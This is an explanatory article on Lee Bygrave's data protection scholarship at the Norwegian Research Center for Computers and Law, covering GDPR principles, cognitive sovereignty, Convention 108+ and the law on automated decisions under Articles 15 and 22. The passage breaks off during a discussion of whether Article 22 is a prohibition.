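# Lee Bygrave's data protection scholarship at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law

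## Bygrave, the Oslo center and the law they study

Lee A. Bygrave is a professor of law at the University of Oslo. Since the 1990s he has written about data protection law, which governs how organisations may collect, use, share and keep information about people. He is best known for two books, *Data Protection Law* (2002) and *Data Privacy Law* (2014), and for a large commentary on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he edits with Christopher Kuner and Christopher Docksey. He has also written at length on the GDPR's Article 22, which covers automated decisions about people, and Article 25, which covers building legal safeguards into computer systems. He is based at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law, a research unit in the Oslo law faculty. Its founders began work in 1970, three years before Sweden passed the first national data protection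 statute.

### How data protection law works

The law applies to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If a bank keeps a record of how a customer has repaid a loan, the customer is the data subject, the person to whom the data relate. The bank is the controller, because it decides why and how to process the record. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, from collection to deletion. If the bank rents storage from a cloud company that handles the record only on the bank's instructions, that company is a processor. These roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls the parties. If the cloud company began using the repayment record to sell its own products, it would become a controller for that use and take on a controller's duties.

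Most of the duties fall on the controller, and Article 5 of the GDPR states them as general principles. The bank needs a legal ground for holding the record (here, the loan contract), and it must treat the customer fairly and be open about what it does. Under the principle of purpose limitation, the bank may not use a record it collected to administer the loan for an incompatible purpose, such as selling it to an employer vetting job applicants. Data minimisation means that the bank may hold only what the purpose requires. That probably includes the dates and amounts of repayments, but it does not include where the customer buys lunch. The accuracy principle requires the bank to correct the record if a clerk logged an on-time payment as late. The bank must also delete or anonymise the record once it no longer needs it, protect it against theft and loss, and be able to demonstrate that it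 has done all this.

The customer can demand a copy of the record, have errors corrected and, in some situations, object to the processing or have the record deleted. An independent supervisory authority in each country hears complaints and can impose fines. These can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach of the core principles.

Applying these principles takes considerable judgment. Article 5 does not specify how many years of repayment history a bank needs to decide on a second loan. Article 6 lists factors for judging whether a new purpose, such as using the old record to decide on that loan, is compatible with the original one, but it gives no formula for weighing them. Courts, supervisory authorities and scholars have to work out the answers, and much of Bygrave's writing tries to explain on what basis they should do so.

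The first data protection laws date from the 1970s. The German state of Hesse passed one in 1970, and others followed as the public became aware of computers and began to worry about how automated processing might affect them. *Background* (2019) traces this history. These early laws applied only within national or regional borders, but data moved across them. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on data protection. States that ratify the convention must write its principles into domestic law, and states outside Europe may join. The Council of Europe modernised the text in 2018. A 2021 article by Bygrave, listed by the University of Oslo, deals with the convention's "Strasbourg effect" on data protection, a counterpart to the better-known "Brussels effect" by which EU rules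 shape law elsewhere.

The EU legislated later, with its Data Protection Directive of 1995 (the 1995 Directive). The directive set a common standard but left each member state to pass its own statute meeting it, so a company operating in several countries still faced several laws. The GDPR replaced the directive with one text that applies directly in every member state. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Norway is not an EU member, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, and the GDPR has applied there under the EEA agreement since July 2018.

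The principles changed much less than the legal rules around them. Article 5 of the GDPR keeps most of the principles in the 1981 convention: fair and lawful processing, specified purposes, relevance, accuracy, and limits on storage. The GDPR's additions mostly concern enforcement, the controller's duty to prove compliance, and obligations such as the one in Article 25. Because of this continuity, a book Bygrave wrote about the law of the 1990s can still be relevant to current law.

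### The center in Oslo

On 16 March 1970 the Institute of Private Law at the University of Oslo set out to organise research on law and electronic data processing, according to the Norwegian journal Lov&Data (2026). The following year the work got its own section, headed by Professor Knut S. Selmer, and a book series, *Jus og EDB* ("Law and EDP"). The section took its English name, the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law, in 1981 and still belongs to the law faculty's Department of Private Law, according to a short history of the same name by the center's then chair, Dag Wiese Schartum (2008). By 2008 the center and its sister unit for e-government together had about thirty researchers.

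Selmer founded the center with Jon Bing, a legal scholar who also wrote science fiction. According to the center's obituary of Bing, University of Oslo's *Jon Bing 1944* (2014), it was the second center of its kind in the world. In *Forord*, Michalsen (2019), the law faculty's dean at the time of the fiftieth-anniversary history, names three problem areas that the center has pursued from the beginning: the protection of personal data, lawyers' use of technology, and the law that governs technology. Lovdata, the database in which Norwegian lawyers look up statutes and judgments, grew out of the second area.

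The work on public administration came from the same interest in what computers can do with legal rules. Since the mid-1970s the center has studied systems that turn such rules into computer programs and apply them to individual cases, as the University of Oslo's *Legal technology* (2013) describes. One of the earliest objects of study was the Norwegian housing benefit scheme. A computer can handle such a benefit well when entitlement depends on data an agency already holds, such as income, rent and household size, but badly when it depends on what is "reasonable". Bing's pioneering 1977 article on the subject has a title that translates as "Computer-friendly Legislation". Schartum's doctoral thesis of 1993 was a legal examination of the program code in the government's own automated decision systems. The code matters because once an agency automates a benefit, the programmer's reading of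 the statute is fixed before anyone applies and decides thousands of cases. If that reading is wrong, every one of those decisions is wrong in the same way, and a lawyer who reads only the statute will not see the error.

This research predates today's concern about algorithms that learn from data by decades. The systems that Bing and Schartum studied followed explicit rules, which a reader could check line by line. But this early work raised two questions close to those Bygrave later took up under Articles 22 and 25: how to keep a machine's decisions answerable to law, and how to build legal requirements into the machine.

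The center helped to make the data protection law that it studied. Schartum writes that it took an active part when two expert committees reported in the early 1970s, and that their reports led to Norway's first data protection statute, the Act relating to personal data filing systems of 1978. What Norwegians call interest theory developed alongside the reports, and Selmer and Ragnar Dag Blekeli presented it in the book *Data og personvern* in 1977. The theory breaks data protection down into the interests that people have in how others handle information about them. Selmer then chaired the board of the Data Inspectorate, Norway's supervisory authority, and Sikt's database entry *Knut S. Selmer* lists him there in 1980. Bing later chaired the body that hears complaints against the authority's decisions.

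In 2008, Schartum judged that interest theory had remained "a Norwegian specialty" and that European principles mainly supplemented it in Norwegian law. The GDPR took effect in Norway ten years later, and because it applies there directly, European principles are now hard to treat as supplements. The theory matters for Bygrave's work as a local habit of thought. Well before he arrived in Oslo, it was common there to ask which interests a data protection rule serves.

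### Bygrave's career

Bygrave came to Oslo from Australia. He earned a bachelor of arts in 1985 and a bachelor of laws in 1989 from the Australian National University, and a doctorate of laws from the University of Oslo in 2000, according to Singapore Management University's *Lee Andrew BYGRAVE*. Schartum dates the thesis defence to 2001. The thesis became the 2002 book, which Schartum called "an international standard work", and later profiles of Bygrave use nearly the same phrase for both books. Schartum was chairing Bygrave's own center when he wrote this, so his praise is weak as outside evidence, though it may well be deserved.

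Australian law belongs to the common law family, in which judges develop much of the law case by case, while Norwegian and EU data protection law starts from statutes. Bygrave has worked in both traditions. In Oslo he has taught English contract law alongside information technology law, and he was a founding co-director of the Cyberspace Law and Policy Centre at the University of New South Wales. His 2015 book, *Internet Governance by Contract*, studies how private agreements govern the internet's infrastructure. In a 2017 talk, he asked whether the European right concerning automated decisions would suit Australia.

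Bygrave is a full professor at the center. The bookseller's notes on the commentary's editors in Abbey's *The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* also describe him as its director, as does Internet Policy Review's author page, *Lee Andrew Bygrave*. The author page is undated, so someone else may now be director. University of Oxford's *Lee Bygrave* lists advisory work for the European Commission, the Nordic Council of Ministers, the Norwegian government and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. It also lists two research projects he led at the center. SIGNAL dealt with the law on the security of internet infrastructure and cloud computing, and VIROS ("Vulnerability in the Robot Society") covered the legal and ethical implications of robots that use AI.

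VIROS helps to explain why Bygrave's later work extends beyond data protection in the narrow sense. A care robot in someone's home collects personal data, but it could also injure that person or be hacked, so the rules on data, product safety and cybersecurity all apply to it. Bygrave's staff page at the University of Oslo lists talks on human oversight under the EU's proposed AI Act (2021), on data protection by design and security by design as "siblings" (2022), and on EU regulation of smart robotics (2024). Several titles suggest doubt, including "Tilting at Windmills?" and "A Flawed Crusade?", both used in 2019 for talks on data protection law and algorithms.

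### The Oxford commentary

A legal commentary explains a statute one provision at a time. Such commentaries are common in continental European law, especially in Germany, and practitioners consult them more often than they read them through. Oxford University Press published *The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR): A Commentary* in February 2020, with Laura Drechsler as assistant editor. Of Bygrave's two co-editors, Kuner was a professor in Brussels who also practised at a law firm, and Docksey is an honorary director general of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

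The 1,390-page book covers all 99 articles of the regulation, with the law as it stood on 1 August 2019. Linkomies reports in *Book review* that nearly thirty other contributors wrote for it, including academics, practising lawyers and officials of EU institutions and data protection authorities. The entries interpret each article together with its recitals, the numbered statements of reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. They cover developments in the member states only where something of substance has happened, and they list academic writing, papers by supervisory authorities and relevant case law. According to the publisher's description in Wildy's *The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, they also cover related laws, such as the directive on data protection in law enforcement. In an introductory chapter, the three editors describe the regulation's background and evolution.

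A commentary has no legal force. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union gives binding interpretations of the GDPR, and a disputed phrase can take years to reach the court. In the meantime, a company's lawyer or a judge in a lower court needs an interpretation to start from, and a standard commentary is an obvious place to look. Some of the contributors are officials who apply the regulation. They know how authorities read it, but they are less likely than an outsider to conclude that the authorities are wrong.

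Most of Bygrave's entries are near the front of the book. Article 4 of the GDPR defines 26 terms, and the commentary gives each its own entry, more than 200 pages in all. Bygrave wrote two of these entries alone, on profiling and supervisory authorities. He wrote ten more with Luca Tosoni, an Oslo colleague, on personal data, processing, controller, processor, consent, genetic data, biometric data, health data, enterprise and international organisation. He also wrote the entries on Article 22 (21 pages) and Article 25 (11 pages) alone.

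The definitions determine who has duties and whether the regulation applies at all. If the cloud company in the earlier example is a processor, most of the customer's claims are against the bank. If a set of records does not count as personal data, nobody has any duty to the customer under the GDPR.

The printed text soon began to date, and in May 2021 the editors, joined by Drechsler and Tosoni, released a free update. *The EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Bygrave, Drechsler and colleagues, 2021) revised the treatment of 49 articles, nearly half of the regulation, to cover seventeen months of developments up to 1 January 2021. Two appendices cover court judgments and the papers of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national supervisory authorities. A second free update, of seven articles, followed on 13 March 2025 (Kuner, *Legal writings*). The free updates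 matter to readers without a law library, since the bookseller Wildy lists the hardback at £412.50.

A second edition seems to be on the way. Wildy gives an ISBN for a "new edition" but no publication date, and Kuner's list of publications, which runs to June 2026, shows only the 2020 book and its two updates.

Whoever revises the book will have to keep up with changes to the GDPR itself. According to a post in NYU's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* archive, the European Commission presented its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to lighten the compliance burden on European businesses, on 19 November 2025. The package includes amendments to the GDPR. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its negotiating position. Gibson Dunn's *European data protection newsletter* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the current definition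 of personal data but add a provision under which pseudonymised data, meaning data stripped of direct identifiers such as names, can fall outside it. If that provision becomes law, the entry on personal data that Bygrave wrote with Tosoni will be among the first to need rewriting.

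## What data protection law protects

Bygrave's 2002 book, *Data Protection Law*, examines whom and what these laws protect, which the statutes often leave open. He argues that the laws serve several interests besides privacy and that companies and other groups can share most of them, whereas the usual view is that the laws protect individual people and their privacy.

Bygrave (2010), in *Privacy and Data Protection in an International Perspective*, points out that the British act of 1998 and the Danish act of 2000 had no clause stating which interests they served, and that such clauses elsewhere were often vague. This matters because a court deciding whether a bank may reuse an old repayment record must weigh what the customer stands to lose, so it needs some idea of which losses count.

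### Privacy and other interests

Privacy makes an awkward yardstick because scholars define it so differently. Bygrave sorts their definitions into four families:

- Non-interference. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote in 1890 of a right "to be let alone".
- Limited access. For the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, writing in 1980, privacy depends on how much others know about a person, how far they have physical access to the person, and how much attention they pay.
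- Control over information. Alan Westin, in *Privacy and Freedom*, called privacy the claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about oneself.
- Control over intimate matters. These definitions borrow from the other families but leave out anything that is not intimate or sensitive.

Writers on data protection mostly favour the third family. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave a version of it legal force in 1983 by recognising a constitutional right to "informational self-determination". Few of these writers think people own the information about them and could charge royalties for its use.

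Bygrave judges that Norwegian scholars went furthest in working out what else the laws protect. Their interest theory includes interests in the quality of data, "citizen-friendly" administration, proportionate control and the rule of law. From the early 1970s they also wrote of an interest in "insight" (*innsyn*), meaning that people should know who processes data about them, which data, and why. Norway's Personal Data Act of 2000 adopted some of this, naming "adequate quality of personal information" among its aims, alongside privacy and personal integrity. Several early German state laws also sought to preserve the separation of powers by giving the legislature access to information that the executive held.

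The duty to keep data accurate is a good test of Bygrave's answer. If a bank clerk logs an on-time payment as late, the mistake does not intrude on the customer, and no additional person sees the record. The false entry arguably reveals less about the customer than a true one would, and repayment dates are hardly intimate. Defining privacy as control explains the duty better, since having an error corrected is a kind of control. But the bank has to keep the record accurate even if the customer never asks to see it, and a customer with a poor history has no right to keep a flattering error. The danger is that the next lender will base a decision on the false record. An interest in data quality explains the duty directly, whereas the concept of privacy has to be stretched to cover it.

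The longer list does not rank the five interests, so someone who accepts it still has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. For example, a bank might ask customers for more documents to make sure its records are accurate, but this works against data minimisation.

The list may also be incomplete. In *Data Protection Law*, a review of the book, Charles Oppenheim (2003) of Loughborough University noted that the European Commission had first defended its draft directive by arguing that inconsistent national laws were harming the single market. He was surprised that Bygrave did not examine this argument and instead assumed that concern for privacy had started the process. The criticism is fair, since Article 1 of the GDPR still aims both to protect individuals and to allow personal data to move freely within the EU. By 2010 Bygrave was paying more attention to commerce, and wrote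 that legislators increasingly wanted the public to accept new information systems, particularly for electronic trade.

### Companies and other groups

The 2002 book discusses at length whether data protection law should cover collective entities, such as companies and associations, as well as individuals. The case for covering them rests on the list of interests, because a company would have no claim to protection if the law served only human dignity. A small firm can lose a loan because a credit agency holds a wrong figure, and its interest in seeing and correcting that figure is much like an individual's. Even Westin defines privacy as a claim of "individuals, groups, or institutions".

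Oppenheim called the discussion interesting but "entirely theoretical", because there was "absolutely no push" to extend the law to such entities and none was likely soon. This slightly overstated the position in 2003, since Norway's 1978 act had covered associations and foundations as well as individuals, and the European Commission had received a report on the data protection of legal persons (companies and similar bodies) in 1998. The prediction has held up well. The GDPR left companies out, and Switzerland, which had long protected them, stopped when its revised act took effect in September 2023. But Oppenheim did not answer Bygrave's question of whether the law's rationale applies only to individuals, and a lack of political demand does not show that Bygrave's argument is wrong.

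In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, a chapter written some two decades after the book, Bygrave shifts the emphasis of the argument. He concedes that the appeal to dignity weakens as the tie between an entity and its human members loosens. A large company behind a strong "corporate veil" therefore has a poor claim, while a family or small business has a better one. The chapter also covers groups with no internal organisation, such as a profession, a class, a neighbourhood or an ethnic group. Bygrave argues that where such a group runs a high risk of discrimination, it has a pressing need to understand the systems that affect it, even if the link to dignity is loose.

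Profiling makes this version of the argument harder to dismiss. Suppose an insurer's model raises prices across one neighbourhood. Each resident can ask for a copy of their own data and may find every entry correct. Only someone who can compare neighbourhoods can see the pattern, and the GDPR gives the neighbourhood as a group no right to make that comparison. Article 80 lets a non-profit body bring complaints for residents, but those complaints concern their individual rights. Oppenheim's objection has less force here because the law is already meant to protect these people but handles their problem only one person at a time.

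### Cognitive sovereignty

The chapter is mainly about an interest that Bygrave calls cognitive sovereignty. This is a person's ability and entitlement to understand their surroundings and their place in them reasonably accurately, and in particular what these mean for the choices open to them.

The term "cognitive sovereignty" (*Wissenssouveränität*) comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. In *Risk Society*, first published in German in 1986, Beck argued that people are less and less able to judge for themselves what is dangerous. Shoppers can't taste a trace of pesticide in an apple, for example, so they depend on laboratories and officials. Beck described this growing dependence on outside experts as a gradual loss of cognitive sovereignty.

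On page 111 of the 2002 book, Bygrave argued that people lack cognitive sovereignty partly because organisations they know little or nothing about hold data on them. One task of data protection law, in this view, is to reduce that deficit and so support public trust. Bygrave found signs of this task in the law's core principles, especially purpose limitation. For example, a customer whose bank keeps to that principle can roughly predict where a repayment record will end up. Bygrave later wrote that the book had neither developed the notion in detail nor related it to machine learning.

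Bygrave returned to the subject because of machine learning. A learning system finds correlations in large sets of data, and its reasoning may not resemble a person's and can move away from its starting point as the system adjusts to feedback. Many organisations also guard their algorithms as trade secrets. But Bygrave notes that a simple decision tree is far easier to explain than a neural network, and that people made opaque decisions long before computers did. One of the chapter's examples is favouritism in the allocation of French childcare places.

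The chapter gives two grounds for saying people are owed this understanding. One is dignity, because people learn who they are partly by knowing where they stand in relation to others. The other is practical, because someone who understood nothing of their surroundings would struggle to survive. The entitlement is a matter of degree and varies with context, so nobody is entitled to be told everything.

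Bygrave thinks people have cognitive sovereignty if they can get reliable knowledge from others and use it. Beck, by contrast, seemed to think they have it only when they can rely mainly on their own knowledge and experience, a standard almost nobody would meet. Bygrave's standard is much more workable for law. For example, a rejected loan applicant would not need to read the bank's code, as long as a competent and trustworthy person could explain the result.

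Cognitive liberty is the right to control one's own thinking, whereas cognitive sovereignty concerns what a person can learn about the outside world. The two support each other, and writers do not always distinguish them. Bygrave notes that the legal scholar Karen Yeung used "cognitive sovereignty" in 2018 for roughly what others call cognitive liberty.

Privacy is also a poor substitute. If a ranking program rejects a job applicant based only on the CV they chose to send, the applicant's privacy is intact on most definitions, because the employer has neither pried nor passed the CV on. But the applicant doesn't know whether the reason was a gap in employment, a missing qualification or the layout of the page, and so can't tell what to change.

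Bygrave has more trouble separating cognitive sovereignty from autonomy. The chapter calls the two distinct, even though the first may depend on the second. But the definition refers to a person's choices, and the job applicant's difficulty is in choosing what to do next. A defender of autonomy could reasonably reply that autonomy has always included understanding one's situation. Bygrave's account also fits well with "relational" theories, which hold that people exercise autonomy within social relationships. It is probably easier to defend the claim that discussions of autonomy tend to overlook the need to understand one's situation, and that a separate name keeps attention on it.

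Bygrave acknowledges that the term may seem a cumbersome and pretentious name for a simple interest. He defends it partly because the usual list of autonomy, integrity, dignity and privacy leaves a gap. His other reason is tactical. He admits that "awareness" or "insight" could serve the same purpose, but thinks the weightier term may help in arguments with organisations that would rather keep their systems secret. The American jurist Paul Freund had made a similar point about privacy, which as a "large concept" could stand up to equally large rivals such as freedom of the press.

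Given that admission, cognitive sovereignty is close to the old Norwegian interest in insight. The main difference is that the Norwegian interest concerned data about oneself, while cognitive sovereignty extends to anything that shapes a person's situation, including how a social media platform chooses the news they see. Data protection law can therefore secure cognitive sovereignty only where personal data are involved, as with the GDPR's duties to explain automated decisions.

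### The name "data privacy law"

Bygrave replaced "protection" with "privacy" in the title of his second major book on the subject. The 2010 article had already argued for this change. "Data protection" is a translation of the German *Datenschutz* and does not indicate what the law is for, and American readers tend to take it to mean data security or intellectual property. "Data privacy" comes closer to naming the main interest the law protects, and it gives European and North American lawyers a shared term.

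The change fits poorly with the 2002 book, which argued that privacy was only one of the interests at stake. The same article says that Europeans usually reserve "data protection" for rules with a wider range of aims than privacy. In *Data Privacy Law, an International Perspective* (2015), a review of the second book, Hielke Hijmans reports Bygrave's view that data privacy covers more than privacy in some respects. The view is familiar to Europeans because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a separate right to data protection, although Hijmans observes that the Court of Justice did not distinguish the two rights systematically. He adds that having "privacy" in the name makes it even less obvious that the field could be wider than privacy. Bygrave gained a larger audience with the new label but had to keep explaining that it is too narrow.

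*Data Privacy Law* (Bygrave, 2014) uses international instruments as a basis for examining national laws. It also relates the field to human rights, administrative law and intellectual property. Hijmans found the book dense and rich, and expected practitioners, officials and academics to use it. Calum Liddle (2014) also welcomed it in a review for the journal SCRIPTed. A bookseller's page quotes him as calling the book "so long overdue" and "not a practitioners handbook", which it was never meant to be. Booksellers choose such quotations to sell books, so the praise deserves less weight than the description.

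Bygrave's 2010 article compares the United States, which then had no comprehensive data protection statute for the private sector and no federal authority devoted to the subject, with other Western countries. Opinion surveys found broadly similar concern about privacy across these countries, and Bygrave explains the legal differences through history and politics. Many Europeans had lived under totalitarian rule, unlike most white Americans and Australians, and Americans distrusted state regulation of private business. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, security also took priority in American policy. Concern can also vary by issue within a country. The British had long resisted national identity numbers of the Scandinavian kind while accepting some of the most extensive video surveillance in the world.

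A data protection authority's formal powers are a poor guide to its results. Bygrave cites David Flaherty's 1989 comparison of five countries, which found that West Germany's federal commissioner, who could only give advice, had more effect on the public sector than Sweden's authority, which could issue binding orders. Bygrave attributes the German success to several causes, including a legalistic administrative culture and persuasive commissioners.

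In the article, Bygrave cautiously concludes that the world's data protection laws are converging. By 2010, well over forty countries had fairly comprehensive laws, and countries worldwide were increasingly ready to adopt at least rudimentary ones. Later events support his view. He had described Singapore as relying on voluntary schemes, and China and India as having considered general laws without passing them, but Singapore legislated in 2012, China in 2021 and India in 2023.

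Similar statutes do not guarantee similar protection, however. Studies of the 1995 Directive found underfunded authorities and patchy compliance even in Europe. Bygrave also agreed with the criticism that most of these rules are procedural, so they make data use fairer and more palatable without seriously limiting it. The dykes built in the name of privacy "have seldom been high and thick", although some European regimes had restricted particular practices.

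### The "Strasbourg Effect"

The Brussels effect, the best-known explanation of how one model of data protection law spreads, rests on the pull of the EU market. In *The ‘Strasbourg Effect’ on data protection in light of the ‘Brussels Effect’*, Bygrave (2021) asks what might give the modernised Convention 108, known as Convention 108+, a similar influence outside Europe. The Council of Europe has no market to offer. Bygrave argues that its influence will depend mainly on the appeal of its ideas and on acculturation, the process by which states adopt the norms of the states they associate with. He sees a secondary role for the EU, which could use its market power to encourage states to join.

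The EU can do this through adequacy findings. When the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there without further safeguards, and recital 105 of the GDPR tells the Commission to take membership of Convention 108 into account. *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection*, a paper urging Canada to consider joining, draws on Bygrave's argument and suggests that properly enforcing Convention 108+ may well be enough for a finding of adequacy, and that many countries could adopt the convention more easily than the GDPR. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a critic of the EU, similarly writes in a report on the spread of EU rules that the EU promoted the original convention as a stepping stone to GDPR-style law.

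The modernised text needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and has not yet received them. Italy's was the twelfth, in July 2021, according to Dissent's *Italy, a 12th ratification for Convention 108+* (2021). Digital Policy Alert's *Ratified Council of Europe Convention No. 108 on Data Protection* (2023) counts Portugal's as the 29th, in October 2023. Council of Europe's *Greece becomes the 32nd and Monaco the 33rd state to ratify* reports two more in March 2025, and its *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026) reports the next in May 2026. Seventeen states therefore ratified in the 27 months after Italy, but only five in the 31 months after Portugal. At the recent rate, the last four would take about two more years. Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further ratifications in its June, September, October or November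 editions.

The delay weakens the mechanism that Bygrave considered most important, because the Council of Europe has to attract outsiders with a text that too few of the convention's existing members have ratified for it to enter into force. The delay does not refute his forecast, which was conditional.

Interest from outside Europe continues. The Council of Europe's page *Parties* lists opinions dated between 2011 and 2017 on requests to join the original convention from nine African and Latin American states, including Argentina, Morocco and Senegal. The Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) records that Brazil, Ecuador and the Philippines took part as observers in June 2026, and that Kazakhstan became an observer. Observers can follow the committee's work without taking on the treaty's obligations. In October Kazakhstan acceded to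 another Council of Europe treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, which has been in force since 2004.

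## Decisions made by machines: from Article 15 to Article 22

Convention 108+ restricts significant decisions about people that computers make alone, which the 1981 convention did not. The EU had adopted a similar rule much earlier, in Article 15 of the 1995 Directive. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) called Article 15 one of the directive's most intriguing provisions and one of the hardest to interpret. He has written about it and its successor, Article 22 of the GDPR, ever since, and has changed his mind on two points.

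### The fears behind Article 15

The idea came from a 1978 French statute, which barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and companies could use such processing in their assessments, but not as the sole basis. Very few countries copied the rule before the directive required it.

The European Commission explained its reasons in two drafts. In 1990 it worried that powerful institutions would make decisions based on a person's "data shadow" and leave the person no way to influence the outcome. In 1992 it worried that officials in those institutions would give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and would stop exercising judgment. Bygrave saw a concern for human dignity behind both worries, because an organisation might treat the record as more authoritative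 than the person.

Bygrave divides profiling into two steps, and Article 15 covered only the second. The first, profile generation, means inferring a set of characteristics from data, and the second, profile application, means treating people in light of them. A bank generates a profile when it finds that customers who move house often tend to repay late, and applies it when it charges a frequent mover more for a loan. A draft of a separate telecommunications directive would have stopped phone companies from building electronic profiles of their subscribers, but legislators dropped the provision. Bygrave expected the limits on using profiles to have some indirect effect on their creation.

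### Four conditions and a bank loan

The right in Article 15 applied only if a case met four conditions:

- Someone had made a decision about a person.
- The decision had legal effects for that person or affected them significantly.
- It rested solely on automated data processing.
- The processing was meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of the person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

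Bygrave tests the rule on the case of a person considering a loan who uses a bank's fully automated assessment service. The person learns that they qualify for a certain sum on certain terms. But the assessment leaves out some details of the person's life that would have led the bank to offer a larger loan on better terms.

The bank is likely to act on the assessment, so the assessment counts as a decision even if the bank calls it advice. In Bygrave's view, it is still a decision when no human seems to have made it, because the program's logic is close enough to human reasoning and, in any case, a person is responsible for programming it.

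It is harder to say whether the effect is significant, because the borrower may be delighted with the offer. Bygrave argues that the borrower's reaction is not decisive, since the bank's terms are objectively worse than they should be. He also thinks the effect has to be significantly adverse, which would exclude purely beneficial decisions and trivial annoyances.

On a strict reading, no decision is based "solely" on automated processing, because people write every program. Bygrave therefore asks whether anyone actively exercised real influence on the outcome. If an employee signs the program's result without assessing it, the decision still rests solely on automated processing.

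The last condition depends on what information the program uses. A program that analyses a customer's payment history evaluates the customer's character, whereas a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty does not. Bygrave was less sure about a pension decision based only on income and assets, though he saw solid grounds for including it.

Even if the loan assessment meets all four conditions, the borrower may still have no right under Article 15. The article made an exception for decisions taken in the course of entering into a contract, provided the organisation granted the person's request, and this borrower got the loan they asked for. The exception rested on the assumption that people who get what they ask for have nothing to complain about, which Bygrave called fallacious. For example, an employer could hire someone solely on the basis of a psychometric test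 that failed to show the person was qualified for a better job.

Bygrave compared the Article 15 right to a "house of cards" because it applied only if every one of its conditions was met, and the data practices common in 2000 could easily cause one to fail. Even after a successful objection, the controller only had to review the criteria behind the decision critically and did not have to change them.

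He nevertheless wanted the underlying principle, that fully automated assessments of character should not be the sole basis for significant decisions, to become a core principle of data protection law worldwide. The prospects were poor because the EU had just left the principle out of its "safe harbor" agreement with the United States on data transfers, so other countries could expect no pressure to adopt it. By 2017, Mendoza and Bygrave could name only a few places outside Europe with an equivalent: Senegal, Angola, Lesotho, South Africa and Macau. The prospects look better now that Brazil and China have adopted comparable rules.

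The right was little used in Europe. In a short paper for *Algorithmic Regulation*, a collection by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), Bygrave called it "a second class right". The Court of Justice had never ruled on it, and among national courts only Germany's had. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the rule did not apply to the credit scores that the agency SCHUFA sells to lenders, because a score merely helped to prepare a decision that a person then made. In 2023 the Court of Justice took a very different view of SCHUFA's scores.

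### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives data subjects a right against decisions that rest "solely on automated processing, including profiling" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has three exceptions, so a bank may fully automate a loan decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents.

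If the bank relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the applicant have a person intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health or religious belief. Even where an exception applies, a decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and safeguards are again required.

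Articles 13 to 15 also require the controller to tell people that such decision-making exists and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 35 requires a controller to assess the risks before beginning systematic and extensive evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. This duty applies even if a human takes part in each decision.

The exception for consent was new, and Bygrave disliked it because most people have little bargaining power against a bank or an insurer. A retailer that charged some website visitors more based on their online records might now avoid the rule by getting their consent. But the customer could still demand human review, so companies had less to gain from asking for consent. His "hunch" in 2017 was that Article 22 would not strengthen the law's control over algorithms, partly because few people would use it.

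Bygrave took a similar view in his longer studies of the period. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) found in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* that Article 22 on its face offered stronger protection than Article 15, but they doubted that it would have much practical impact. Bygrave (2019) argued in *Minding the Machine v2.0* that significant weaknesses in Articles 22 and 25 were likely to stop them from making automated systems more accountable.

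By the time he wrote his chapter on machine learning, Bygrave viewed Article 22 somewhat more favourably. He thought its most valuable achievement was the right to demand proper human review of a significant automated decision, at least where no statute authorised the decision, and he did not expect the article to go unused as Article 15 had.

The chapter also answers critics who doubt that Article 22 is needed. Dimitra Kamarinou, Christopher Millard and Jatinder Singh suggested in 2016 that machines might soon decide more fairly than people, in which case it could make sense to let people appeal from a human to a machine. Bygrave replies that Article 22 applies only to decisions with serious effects and so does not treat machine decisions as bad in themselves. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if a program judges loan applicants more fairly than a loan officer does, the gain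 matters most in the serious cases that Article 22 covers. A better defence is that the article mostly requires a human to be available, and an applicant who trusts the machine need not ask for one.

### Two changes of mind

In 2017 Mendoza and Bygrave argued that Article 22, like Article 15 before it, applied only to decisions that involved profiling. Bygrave reversed this view in his 2020 entry in the Oxford commentary, arguing that profiling is just one kind of automated processing that can trigger the article. He repeats this in the machine learning chapter, where a footnote lists his own 2017 work among those of commentators who "argue otherwise".

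The difference matters for simple systems. A program that calculates housing benefit from income, rent and household size applies fixed rules and arguably evaluates nobody's personality. Article 22 would probably not cover it on the 2017 reading, but does on the later one if the effects are serious enough. The later reading fits the text better, since "including profiling" suggests that profiling is one example of automated processing. Bygrave adds that most of the systems in question probably involve profiling anyway.

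His other change of mind, which had larger consequences, concerns whether Article 22(1) prohibits these decisions, subject to the exceptions, or only gives people a right that they must invoke. Suppose a bank's program rejects a thousand loan applications and no exception applies. The bank has broken the law a thousand times if the article is a prohibition, but if it is a right to invoke, the bank does not breach Article 22 until an applicant objects, and many applicants will not know that a program made the decision.

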